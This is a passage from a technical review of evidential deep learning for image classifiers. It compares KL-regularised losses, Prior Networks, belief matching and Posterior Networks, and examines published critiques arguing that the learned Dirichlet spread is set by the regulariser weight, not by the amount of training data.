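The regulariser makes the mean prediction underconfident on ambiguous inputs. Suppose again that a network can't tell a group of photographs apart, and that 80% show foxes, 10% dogs and 10% wolves. Whenever the label is dog or wolf, the evidence for fox counts as misleading and is penalised. At full weight, the average loss over the group is lowest near Dir(3.1, 1, 1). The spread is now wide, but the mean probability of fox is only 0.61, well below the 80% of photographs that show foxes.

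Removing the KL regulariser shows how much of the reported uncertainty comes from it. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different KL weights, then altered the test images to cause mistakes. Without the regulariser, accuracy fell as the alterations grew stronger, but vacuity stayed low. With a larger weight, vacuity rose with the alterations, although accuracy was lower. They saw the same pattern in a network that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored codes. Without the regulariser, its vacuity stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.005 for every choice, right or wrong. With a weight of 0.01, the low-vacuity choices were more often correct.

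### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales train Prior Networks to output a specified Dirichlet distribution for each image. For a training photograph with label vector $y$, the target is $\text{Dir}(1 + \nu y)$, where $\nu$ is a large number. With $\nu = 100$, a fox photograph has the target Dir(101, 1, 1). Training also uses a second set of images, unlike any the network has to classify, whose target is the flat Dir(1, 1, 1). The loss is the KL divergence between target and output, averaged over both sets.

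KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction turns out to matter. The 2018 version uses the forward divergence, $\text{KL}[\text{target} \,\|\, \text{output}]$, which is large wherever the target has density and the output has little. A 2019 version uses the reverse, $\text{KL}[\text{output} \,\|\, \text{target}]$, which is large wherever the output has density and the target has little. If every photograph of a kind has the same label, both are smallest when the output equals the target. For the group with 80% foxes, they lead to very different places:

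- Under the forward divergence with $\nu = 100$, the best single output is about Dir(0.55, 0.20, 0.20). The output has to cover three sharp peaks at once, one per label, and a Dirichlet can do that only by piling its density up at the corners. The probability of fox is 0.58, and the total concentration, 0.95, is lower than that of a distribution with no evidence.
- Under the reverse divergence, the best output is Dir(81, 11, 11), a single peak near the true probabilities.

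This fits the findings that *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) reports from the literature. The forward version needs an additional cross-entropy term to reach high accuracy, while the reverse version can outperform the forward version without one.

The flat target is the most direct way to make a network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but it requires choosing which unfamiliar images to train on. The networks that Hein and colleagues trained on noise learned to recognise noise but stayed confident about unfamiliar objects, and a network trained with a flat Dirichlet target could easily fail the same way. Shen and colleagues also found that the benefit of the extra images was sensitive to the network's architecture.

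### Belief matching

The method in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) needs no unfamiliar images. It treats the class probabilities of each input as unknown, gives them a prior distribution, and has the network output an approximation to the posterior, the distribution after seeing the label. The prior represents the assumed noise in the labels.

The loss comes from variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by minimising a bound. For a uniform prior, any distribution $q$ over class probabilities satisfies

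$$-\log P(y = c) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p_c] + \text{KL}\left[q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the expected cross-entropy. The second is a KL regulariser like that of Sensoy and colleagues, but it also covers the correct class. Belief matching minimises the right-hand side, usually with a weight $\lambda$ on the second term.

With three classes, the left-hand side is log 3, or 1.099, because the uniform prior gives each label a probability of one third. For a fox photograph, the right-hand side is 0.833 + 0.265 = 1.099 for Dir(2, 1, 1), 2.17 for Dir(8, 1, 1) and 3.77 for Dir(80, 10, 10). Dir(2, 1, 1) reaches the bound exactly because it is the true posterior after one fox label. At full weight, the bound therefore counts each label as a single observation and leaves the network very unsure, with a probability of only 0.5 for fox on a photograph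 that clearly shows one. Practical versions use a much smaller $\lambda$.

### Posterior Networks

Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtract an entropy bonus from the expected cross-entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\log p_c] - \lambda\, h(\text{Dir}(\alpha))$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, which is highest for the uniform distribution. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution equals $-h$ minus a constant, so this loss is equivalent to the belief-matching loss with a uniform prior.

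The real novelty is in how the network arrives at its parameters. In an ordinary evidential network the parameters are direct outputs, and nothing in training on familiar inputs determines what they will be for unfamiliar ones. Posterior Networks instead compute

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, f_k(x)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$ and $f_k(x)$ is the probability density of the input's internal features under a model fitted to that class. Suppose the training set has 79 foxes, and a new photograph has a density of 0.1 under the fox model and almost zero under the others. The output is then about Dir(8.9, 1, 1). Far from all the training data, every density approaches zero and the output approaches Dir(1, 1, 1), without any unfamiliar images in training.

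This works only as well as the density models do, and densities are hard to estimate when there are many features. Shen and colleagues found that the density models may fail even with a moderate number of features. In their comparison on CIFAR images, neither density-based counts nor training on unfamiliar images had a clear advantage over plain belief matching.

### One target behind three losses

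Shen and colleagues prove that reverse-KL Prior Networks, belief matching and Posterior Networks minimise the same quantity on labelled data. The argument is short. The logarithm of the density of $\text{Dir}(1 + \nu y)$ is $\nu \log p_c$ plus a constant, so for any output distribution $q$

$$\text{KL}\left[q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1 + \nu y)\right] = \text{KL}\left[q \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\right] + \nu\, \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p_c] + \text{constant}$$

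Dividing the Prior Network loss by $\nu$ and setting $\lambda = 1/\nu$ gives the belief-matching loss. A Prior Network trained with a target concentration of 100 on its labelled photographs is therefore a belief-matching network with a KL weight of 0.01.

Now let $\eta$ be the true class probabilities of an input. Averaging over the labels replaces $-\log p_c$ by $-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k$, which turns the target into

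$$\text{Dir}\left(1 + \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the ideal output, the one that a flexible enough network would produce with unlimited data. For $\eta$ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) it depends on the weight as follows:

| KL weight $\lambda$ | Ideal output | Total concentration | Probability of fox | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.8, 1.1, 1.1) | 4 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Dir(9, 2, 2) | 13 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
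| 0.01 | Dir(81, 11, 11) | 103 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | Dir(801, 101, 101) | 1,003 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The total concentration is always $K + 1/\lambda$, regardless of the number of training photographs. This strongly affects whether the spread can represent epistemic uncertainty.

The weight also has to suit the number of classes, because a weight that works for ten classes can make a network with 100 classes badly underconfident. When an input clearly belongs to one class, the ideal output gives that class a probability of $(1 + \lambda)/(1 + K\lambda)$. With 100 classes, that is 0.10 at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.001$.

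Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with regulariser weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 and measured how well the networks' uncertainty separated familiar images from four sets of unfamiliar ones. The average AUROC was always better at smaller weights. The smallest weight, 0.0001, gives a target concentration of about 10,000, so the networks detected unfamiliar images best when they were trained to be nearly certain about familiar ones.

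The formula doesn't describe the original method of Sensoy and colleagues, whose regulariser leaves out the correct class. For a photograph that clearly shows a fox, their loss has no finite target, so evidence for fox can grow without limit. With the full regulariser and $\lambda = 0.01$, the target is Dir(101, 1, 1). Shen and colleagues include this 2018 loss in their unified framework, but they write it with the KL term over all classes. Even in that form, the target has no simple formula because of the squared error.

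### Photographs the network stops learning from

An evidential network should output zero evidence for an unfamiliar photograph, but Pandey and Yu (2023) proved in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* that when it does so for a training example, it learns nothing from that example.

The reason lies in the function that turns the final-layer output $z_k$ into evidence $e_k$. By the chain rule, the training signal is

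$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} \cdot \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k}$$

and the second factor goes to zero as the evidence does, whatever the label is. Its size for the three usual functions is:

| Output $z_k$ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 148 |

An ordinary softmax classifier doesn't have this problem, because when the logit of the correct class is far too low, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that logit is close to −1, its largest possible size.

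Pandey and Yu demonstrated the effect by training a small network on only four images of handwritten digits, using ReLU and the expected squared error without a regulariser. After a few iterations the network output zero evidence for two of the images, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for the rest of the run. The same network with softmax and cross-entropy soon classified all four correctly.

The KL regulariser can't fix this because its penalty is zero when there is no evidence. It makes the problem worse by lowering evidence for the wrong classes without raising evidence for the correct one, which moves misclassified photographs towards the region where learning stops. After Pandey and Yu trained networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images for 200 epochs with a KL weight of 1, vacuity was still 0.99 or higher for all 50,000 images with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus and 48,318 with the exponential.

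The last figure weakens their case for the exponential function, which they recommend because its slope is larger than that of softplus for negative outputs. It is larger only by a factor of $1 + e^{z}$, which is below two for any negative output $z$ and almost exactly one deep in the region where learning stops. The exponential has a clearer advantage when a network has gathered a lot of evidence for a wrong class. With 100 classes, evidence of 1,000 for one wrong class and cross-entropy on the mean, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's output is 0.0009 with softplus and 0.91 with the exponential, so only the exponential corrects the mistake at a reasonable speed.

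Their repair is an additional term that raises the evidence for the correct class $c$:

$$L_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{K}{S} \log e_c$$

Training treats the vacuity $K/S$ as a fixed weight. With the exponential function, $\log e_c = z_c$, so the regulariser's slope with respect to $z_c$ is $-K/S$. The slope is −1 when there is no evidence, as with cross-entropy, and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. The number of CIFAR-100 training images stuck at a vacuity of 0.99 or higher fell from 48,318 to 30.

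The effect on accuracy depends on the rest of the loss. With the exponential function and expected squared error, test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.0% to 75.7%. With cross-entropy on the mean, it rose only from 76.1% to 76.4%. Squared error cannot exceed 2 for one example, so its training signal is weak and a regulariser can overwhelm it more easily.

Raising evidence on training photographs didn't make the network too sure of unfamiliar ones in the one test that Pandey and Yu report. With the repair, average vacuity fell from 0.32 to 0.27 on CIFAR-100 test images, but only from 0.77 to 0.76 on photographs of house numbers.

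Pandey and colleagues extended the repair in 2025 to other activation functions. The term becomes $-(K/S)\,z_c$ and applies only while $z_c$ is negative, so it gives a gradient even where ReLU has none. They also propose a function that equals $e^{z}$ for negative outputs and $z + 1$ for positive ones, so that evidence grows only linearly when outputs are large. The gains were small at moderate settings, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus and from 75.5% to 75.9% with the new function. At a KL weight of 1, the repair raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%.

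### When calibration error hides a collapse

The run with 34.3% accuracy had an expected calibration error of only 1.6%, because it gave nearly uniform predictions for many test images and its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The repaired network was right twice as often but had a calibration error of 26.4%, because it was much less confident than it should have been. Choosing between them by calibration error would therefore select the less accurate network.

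Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, describe a more extreme case. They trained two evidential networks on CIFAR-100 from random starting weights, with the same architecture and expected squared error, and changed only how they scheduled the KL weight. The network whose weight rose gradually reached a stable accuracy with a moderate total concentration. The other collapsed:

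| | Gradual schedule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | stable | 1%, the level of chance |
| Average total concentration | bounded | about 10 million |
| Expected calibration error | 0.075 | 0.0025 |

The collapsed network gave each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% and was right 1% of the time, so it was close to perfectly calibrated.

This differs from the failure that Pandey and Yu found, although the mean predictions look the same. A network with no evidence has a vacuity of one, so at least it reports that it doesn't know. At a total concentration of 10 million, vacuity is 0.00001, and the network reports near-certainty that all 100 classes are equally likely. The spread is useless as well. If all classes have the same probability, the variance of each is

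$$\frac{K - 1}{K^2 (S + 1)}$$

which is tiny and contains nothing about the input except $S$. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki found that right and wrong answers had almost the same variances, so a system could not use them to decide when to withhold an answer.

They attribute the collapse to the missing schedule, but the formulas don't quite support this. The KL penalty is smallest when $S$ equals 100. With equal parameters summing to 10 million, it would exceed 500 per example, while the variance term in the expected squared error can fall by at most 0.01. A working KL term would have pulled $S$ back down, so the penalty probably had little or no effect in the collapsed run.

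Their remedy, which comes from earlier work of their own, is a weight that rises in a straight line over the whole of training and shrinks with the number of classes:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_0}{K} \cdot \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of epochs and $\lambda_0$ sets the final strength. With 100 classes, 200 epochs and $\lambda_0 = 1$, the weight is 0.0005 after ten epochs and 0.01 at the end. The schedule of Sensoy and colleagues reaches 1 by the tenth epoch. Dividing by $K$ agrees with the ideal-output formula, in which the same weight lowers confidence much more when there are more classes. They also mention a simpler penalty, proportional to $\log(1 + S)$, which acts directly on the total concentration and needs no reference distribution.

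### Bayesian readings of the weight

Two papers from May 2026 try to replace these adjustments with a derivation. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a generalised form of Bayesian updating in which a label can count as more or less than one observation. If a label counts as $\tau$ observations, a prior $\text{Dir}(\alpha_0)$ becomes $\text{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \tau y)$. Approximating this posterior with the network's output gives the belief-matching loss with $\lambda = 1/\tau$.

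The KL weight then has a plain meaning. A weight of 0.01 treats every label as 100 identical observations, and a weight of 1 treats it as one. Read this way, the schedule of Sensoy and colleagues starts by counting each label ten times and ends by counting it once. The reading is only approximate for their method, since their regulariser omits the correct class. Liu and colleagues object to that omission because it breaks the link with Bayesian updating, and they keep the KL term over all classes. (Their summary table describes the original penalty as applying only to misclassified examples. It applies to any example with evidence for a wrong class, including the correctly classified fox with Dir(80, 10, 10).)

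They set the number of observations by a rule:

$$\tau_t = \frac{C_\tau}{\sum_{i \le t} \mathbb{E}[S(x_i)]}$$

where $C_\tau$ is a constant and the sum adds up the average total concentration over training so far. A network that accumulates evidence quickly therefore meets a stronger KL penalty sooner. They also let the starting value of the Dirichlet parameters shrink as evidence grows. The parameters sum to $K$ when there is no evidence, and the prior's share of that sum falls towards a constant. With ten classes and a constant of 2, one unit of total evidence already reduces it from 10 to 2.7.

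The derivation explains what the weight means but doesn't determine its value, because $C_\tau$ still has to be tuned. The results are also mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and vacuity as the score, the average AUPR for detecting house numbers was 92.6, against 85.0 for R-EDL, but it varied by 6.0 points between runs. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, the average was 85.4, against 87.7 for R-EDL.

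Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, propose a similar loss to address a different problem. Because the original regulariser ignores the correct class, a network can lower its loss by enlarging its internal features and weights, which inflates the evidence for the correct class without making the network any better at recognising it. An unfamiliar image that produces large features then also receives a lot of evidence. Their loss adds a KL term over all classes to the expected squared error. They derive this loss as a variational bound by assuming that the label equals the class probabilities plus Gaussian noise.

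They add a limit in the output layer. The network learns one reference vector $r_k$ per class and computes

$$e_k = \text{softplus}\left(\gamma\,(\cos(\hat{x}, r_k) - m)\right)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the vector of internal features and $\gamma$ and $m$ are learned numbers. The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so larger features no longer mean more evidence, and no class can receive more than $\text{softplus}(\gamma(1 - m))$.

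The strongest support for their diagnosis comes from medical images. They trained on blood cells and tested on three other kinds of medical image. The original evidential method had an average AUROC of 29.9%, well below chance, so it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the blood cells. Their method reached 75.3%. On CIFAR-10, the gain over Re-EDL, which has no regulariser, was smaller. Their method scored 93.6% against 90.9% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and 87.6% against 87.4% when they came from CIFAR-100. All of their method's scores are for the new regulariser and the new output layer together.

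Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that one is the best starting value for the Dirichlet parameters, but it assumes that no starting value may be below one. They derive an upper bound on the error on new data that grows with the sum of the starting values, and conclude that these values should be as small as possible. Without the assumption, smaller values such as the 0.1 that R-EDL allows would reduce the bound further. Reducing an upper bound on the error also does not guarantee a lower error.

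They weight the regulariser by 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and this moves the minimum of their squared-error loss far from a confident prediction. For a perfectly clear photograph, the loss as they write it is smallest near Dir(1.35, 1, …, 1), which gives the correct class a probability of 0.13. A trained network need not reach that minimum, and it can still rank the correct class first, as their 92.3% accuracy shows. But its total concentration then depends more on the weight and the training schedule than on the photographs.

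## Whether the learned spread measures what the model does not know

An evidential network reports a spread for every photograph, but at the minimum of the usual losses the total concentration is $K + 1/\lambda$, which depends on the KL weight $\lambda$ and not on the number of training photographs. This is a problem if the spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which should fall as more data make the estimates of the true class probabilities more precise, and vanish when the data are unlimited. Bengs and colleagues formalized this requirement in 2022 and proved that the usual losses do not meet it. Some of their proofs contain an error, but the main conclusion holds after correction.

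### A test with coin tosses

The test concerns a coin with an unknown probability of heads. After $N$ tosses, the learner outputs whichever distribution over that probability has the lowest total loss on the tosses. A loss passes if this distribution meets two requirements:

- Its average uncertainty never rises as $N$ grows, and at some point falls.
- It converges to a point mass on the coin's true probability, meaning that all its weight ends up on that one value.

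Any measure of uncertainty works if it is highest for the uniform distribution and lowest for point masses. A coin is an easy case because every toss gives information about the same probability. But a photograph usually has only one label, so a network has to rely on similar photographs for information about its label probabilities.

Bengs and colleagues first consider an expected loss with no regulariser. Let $Q$ be any distribution over the class probabilities and $m$ its mean. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives

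$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[L(p, y_n)] \;\ge\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} L(m, y_n)$$

The right-hand side is the total loss of a point mass at $m$, so replacing any distribution with a point mass at its mean never raises the loss. The best point mass is at the observed frequency, so the minimiser puts all its weight on 0.7 whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or 70,000 heads in 100,000.

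This loss meets the second requirement, since the observed frequency converges to the true probability. It fails the first, because the reported uncertainty is already as low as possible after one toss. (Strictly, no Dirichlet is a point mass, so training would increase the parameters forever.)

Bengs and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with ordinary probability forecasts. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we score a forecast of 70% heads by drawing a guess from it and counting errors. These guesses are wrong 42% of the time, while always guessing heads is wrong only 30% of the time. A forecaster who claims certainty about heads therefore scores better than one who gives the correct probability.

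### The simulation with a regulariser

A regulariser that penalises narrow distributions changes the minimiser. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, using expected squared error and an entropy penalty with weight $\lambda$. They searched for the minimiser among mixtures of two Dirichlets and averaged over ten runs. To measure uncertainty, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy in bits, which is 0 if all the weight is in one bin and 9.97 for the uniform distribution. The results for the fair coin were:

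| Weight $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

They overstate the last row when they read it as a distribution still far from a point mass after 100,000 tosses. An entropy of 4.87 bits corresponds to a spread over about 29 of the 1,000 bins, and the entropy is still falling. For 1,000 tosses or more, the figures closely match a normal distribution with variance $\lambda/(2N)$. At $\lambda = 10$, its standard deviation is 0.007 after 100,000 tosses and would be 0.0007 after ten million, so this uncertainty does vanish with more tosses.

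The simulation shows that the width is arbitrary. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.0016 after 100,000 tosses of the fair coin and 0.0007 for the 5% coin. The simulated widths depend on $\lambda$ and are nearly the same for both coins. A weight of 0.5 happens to give the right width for the fair coin, but for the 5% coin it gives more than twice the right width.

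A variance of $\lambda/(2N)$ is what we get if the penalty counts once against the summed loss of all $N$ tosses. The minimiser then has a density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{N (p - \bar{y})^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of heads and $\bar{y}$ the observed frequency. Evidential networks pay the penalty once per training example. The factor $N$ then cancels, and at $\lambda = 10$ the distribution stays almost flat however many tosses there are. Bengs and colleagues make this point in words when they note that the influence of the prior doesn't diminish with more data, because there is one prior for every training example. The simulation therefore understates the difficulty for real networks.

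### The error in the proofs

The 2022 paper contains two theorems about the weight $\lambda$, in addition to its result for unregularised losses. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of both theorems set the entropy of a point mass to 0, when it should be minus infinity.

The entropy here is differential entropy, which is defined for continuous quantities and can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has differential entropy $\log w$, which is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −6.9 for 0.001, and has no lower limit as the interval shrinks. It is easy to confuse with the binned entropy in the simulation, which is 0 for a point mass.

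Since the penalty is $-\lambda$ times the differential entropy, a point mass has an infinite penalty at any positive $\lambda$. The three theorems fare differently once this is put right:

| Theorem of Bengs and colleagues | After the correction |
|---|---|
| 1. With no regulariser, the minimiser is a point mass at every sample size. | Holds. The proof doesn't involve entropy. |
| 2. If $\lambda$ is too large, the minimiser doesn't converge to a point mass on the truth. | The proof fails, but the conclusion is true for every positive $\lambda$, large or small. |
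| 3. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the minimiser is a point mass at every sample size. | Does not hold. Any positive $\lambda$ rules out a point mass. |

The simulation gave an entropy of 0 at $\lambda = 0.00001$ for every sample size, but this does not by itself confirm Theorem 3. With 100 tosses, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so nearly all of the distribution can fit into a single bin even if it is not a point mass.

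Shen and colleagues derive the corrected results from their theorem that training fits the output for each input to a fixed target, $\text{Dir}(1 + \eta/\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the vector of true class probabilities. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the target narrows to a point mass on $\eta$, so a model trained without a regulariser becomes certain too early. For any fixed positive $\lambda$, the target keeps the same width even with unlimited data, so a model trained with a regulariser stays uncertain.

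### A spread set by the weight

Consider again photographs of one kind that a network can't tell apart, with 80% foxes, 10% dogs and 10% wolves. Bayesian counting from a uniform start gives a distribution that narrows as photographs accumulate. A network trained to the minimum of the belief-matching loss with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives the same distribution every time:

| Photographs of this kind | Bayesian counting | Network, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
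|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(9, 2, 2) | Dir(81, 11, 11) |
| 100 | Dir(81, 11, 11) | Dir(81, 11, 11) |
| 10,000 | Dir(8001, 1001, 1001) | Dir(81, 11, 11) |

Under Bayesian counting, the standard deviation of the probability of fox falls from 0.12 after ten photographs to 0.04 after 100 and 0.004 after 10,000. For the network it is always 0.04, which is too small after ten photographs and too large after 10,000. It is right after 100 because 100 happens to equal $1/\lambda$.

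One possible fix, which Bengs and colleagues consider, is to reduce $\lambda$ as the data grow. This works for a single coin, since $\lambda = 1/N$ reproduces Bayesian counting. They object that whoever sets the schedule then controls the learner's uncertainty. A data set of photographs may also contain 10,000 of one kind and ten of another, so no single weight can suit both.

They trace the failure to the loss. A nearly uniform distribution is a good output when there are few data and a bad one when there are many, but the loss compares a distribution with one label and does not account for how many other labels there were.

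Even perfect knowledge of the truth doesn't lead to a narrow distribution. With expected cross-entropy and $\lambda = 0.25$, a learner who knew that a coin was fair would minimize the loss by reporting Dir(3, 3). About 95% of draws from it put the probability of heads between 0.15 and 0.85. Bengs and colleagues suggest that such an output means "knowing the prediction does not matter", since a draw from a wide distribution gives only slightly more loss than the true probability when the outcome is so unpredictable.

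These calculations describe the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. Shen and colleagues therefore trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, on test data. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but the mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found similar behaviour on synthetic two-dimensional data.

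The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is unreliable too. It should depend only on the true class probabilities, but when Shen and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the estimate moved with it. The target formula explains why. For true probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and unlimited data, splitting the entropy of the mean prediction into its two parts gives:

| KL weight $\lambda$ | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
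|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.760 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.657 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.641 | 0.001 |
| Correct values | 0.639 | 0 |

Both estimates approach the correct values as $\lambda$ shrinks, but only because the data are unlimited here. With ten photographs, a small $\lambda$ would make the network far too certain.

The formula doesn't cover the original method of Sensoy and colleagues, which sets no finite target for the total concentration on a photograph that clearly shows a fox. The total can keep growing with further training on the same photographs, so it doesn't measure the amount of data either.

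### Why no loss on single labels rewards the true spread

In their 2023 paper on second-order scoring rules, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined whether a different loss could avoid this failure. They extended the idea of a proper scoring rule from forecasts of labels to forecasts of distributions over class probabilities, and concluded that virtually no such rule can exist, even if we grant that there is a true distribution to report.

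A short calculation shows the obstacle. The probability of a label depends only on the mean $m$ of the true distribution $Q^*$, so the expected loss of reporting some distribution $Q$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \, L(Q, k)$$

Every possible report has the same expected loss whether $Q^*$ is Dir(8, 1, 1) or Dir(80, 10, 10). Any report that is best in one case is therefore best in the other, so a loss can't reward a forecaster for telling them apart. At best, reporting either distribution gives the same expected loss, as it does with cross-entropy on the mean. Expected squared error and expected cross-entropy do worse, because they give the narrower distribution a lower loss whichever one is true.

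Shen and colleagues think this result has limited practical reach because it applies to losses that compare the forecast with a label. If someone can construct a reasonable target distribution another way, such as by training several networks on different parts of the data, a single network can learn to reproduce it by minimizing a KL divergence between the target and its output. In that case, the obstacle is the use of labels as targets rather than the Dirichlet output.

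### Comparison with retraining

Testing whether uncertainty shrinks with more data doesn't show how large it should be at a given sample size. To judge that, Jürgens and colleagues use their reference distribution, which is the spread of an ordinary classifier's predictions when it is retrained on fresh training sets of the same size.

For the kind of photograph that shows a fox 80% of the time, the estimates from fresh sets of 10, 100 and 10,000 photographs have standard deviations of about 0.13, 0.04 and 0.004. These are close to the Bayesian figures, so the two approaches give nearly the same target for an evidential network's output.

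Jürgens and colleagues argue that a matching evidential network should reproduce the reference, since the network's spread is supposed to express how far its own ordinary prediction can be trusted. But they don't regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the ordinary classifier's architecture, loss and optimiser.

A two-class simulation compared evidential 95% intervals with reference intervals, using 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples with inputs between 0 and 0.5. With expected cross-entropy and no regulariser, the evidential intervals were so narrow that the predicted distribution was close to a point mass at each input. An entropy penalty with weight 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference intervals, most of all for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data.

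Jürgens and colleagues explain this by rewriting the regularised loss as a constrained problem. Minimising a loss plus a penalty on certainty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while holding the total uncertainty over the training examples at a fixed level. The penalty's weight sets that level, so training can divide the uncertainty among the examples but can't change the total to suit the data.

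The theorem based on this argument is weaker than the experiments. It states that, for any data source, the evidential distribution differs from the reference for some weight and some input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen weight could match the reference everywhere. Shen and colleagues' fixed target is more informative. It does not change with the sample size, but the reference does, so a weight that matches the reference at one sample size must fail to match it at another.

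### Three defences of the spread

Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept these results but dispute what the spread measures. Liu and colleagues say it measures distributional uncertainty, a term from Malinin and Gales's work on Prior Networks. On this view, predictive uncertainty has three sources: randomness in the label, uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input, and uncertainty about the network's weights. An evidential network has a single set of weights, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about them. Its Dirichlet represents the uncertainty about the class probabilities.

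In support, they show that for large total concentrations the mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{K - 1}{2S}$$

For Dir(80, 10, 10) this gives 0.010, which is correct to three decimal places. Vacuity is also inversely proportional to $S$, so it measures nearly the same thing. The agreement between these two measures of the spread is useful, but it doesn't connect $S$ to the data. Liu and colleagues concede that the spread doesn't reach zero with unlimited data.

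Shen and colleagues argue that the learned spread does not measure what the model does not know. They reason that nothing in a model with a single set of weights varies with the choice of training data, so only the artificial target in the loss defines the distribution over class probabilities. In their view, distributional uncertainty requires randomness in training, such as different subsets of the data or different starting weights.

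They offer another account of why evidential networks often do well in practice, which is that these networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Energy-based detection, a method from 2020, assigns each input the energy

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

where the $z_k$ are the logits of an ordinary classifier. If the Dirichlet parameters are $e^{z_k}$, the energy is $-\log S$. The 2020 method trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty that pushes the energy down on familiar inputs and up on unfamiliar ones, until each passes a threshold. A Prior Network with three classes and a target concentration of 100 does almost the same thing. It pushes $S$ towards roughly 100 on familiar inputs, where the energy is −4.6, and towards 3 on unfamiliar ones, where it is −1.1.

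This explains why Shen and colleagues found better detection at smaller KL weights. A smaller weight raises the target for familiar inputs, which widens the gap between them and unfamiliar ones. The wider gap does not measure how much the network has learned about the familiar inputs.

This explanation works best for methods that include unfamiliar images in training. Belief matching and the original evidential method have no term that lowers $S$ on unfamiliar inputs, so any gap in $S$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. In a ReLU network with exponential outputs, $S$ grows without limit in any direction in which at least one logit keeps rising, whereas detecting unfamiliar inputs requires $S$ to be low on them.

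The third defence is that many uses need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, not accurate amounts. Jürgens and colleagues themselves point out that this is true of detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting adversarial examples and choosing which examples to label next. To detect unfamiliar inputs, for example, inputs with more reported uncertainty need only be more likely to be unfamiliar, whatever the scale.

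Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) rely on this argument in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*. They model the probability of a click on a search result as the probability that the user looks at its position times the probability that the item is attractive. They train a model to output a distribution for each of these two probabilities. Even if every item has many recorded clicks, a point mass still minimises the loss, because the average likelihood over a distribution can't exceed the likelihood at the best single setting. They accept this, following Nis Meinert and colleagues (2023), who argued that evidential methods are a useful heuristic and not an exact measurement. They expect an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the model from collapsing to a point mass in practice.

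Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested the model on simulated clicks, where they knew the true probability that a user looks at each of five positions. With their best training procedure, the learned distributions concentrated around the true values, and the model predicted held-out clicks better than one that outputs single probabilities. This is good evidence that the distributions are centred in the right place, but their widths are harder to assess. They note that there is no standard way to evaluate epistemic uncertainty, and they inspected the five distributions by eye.

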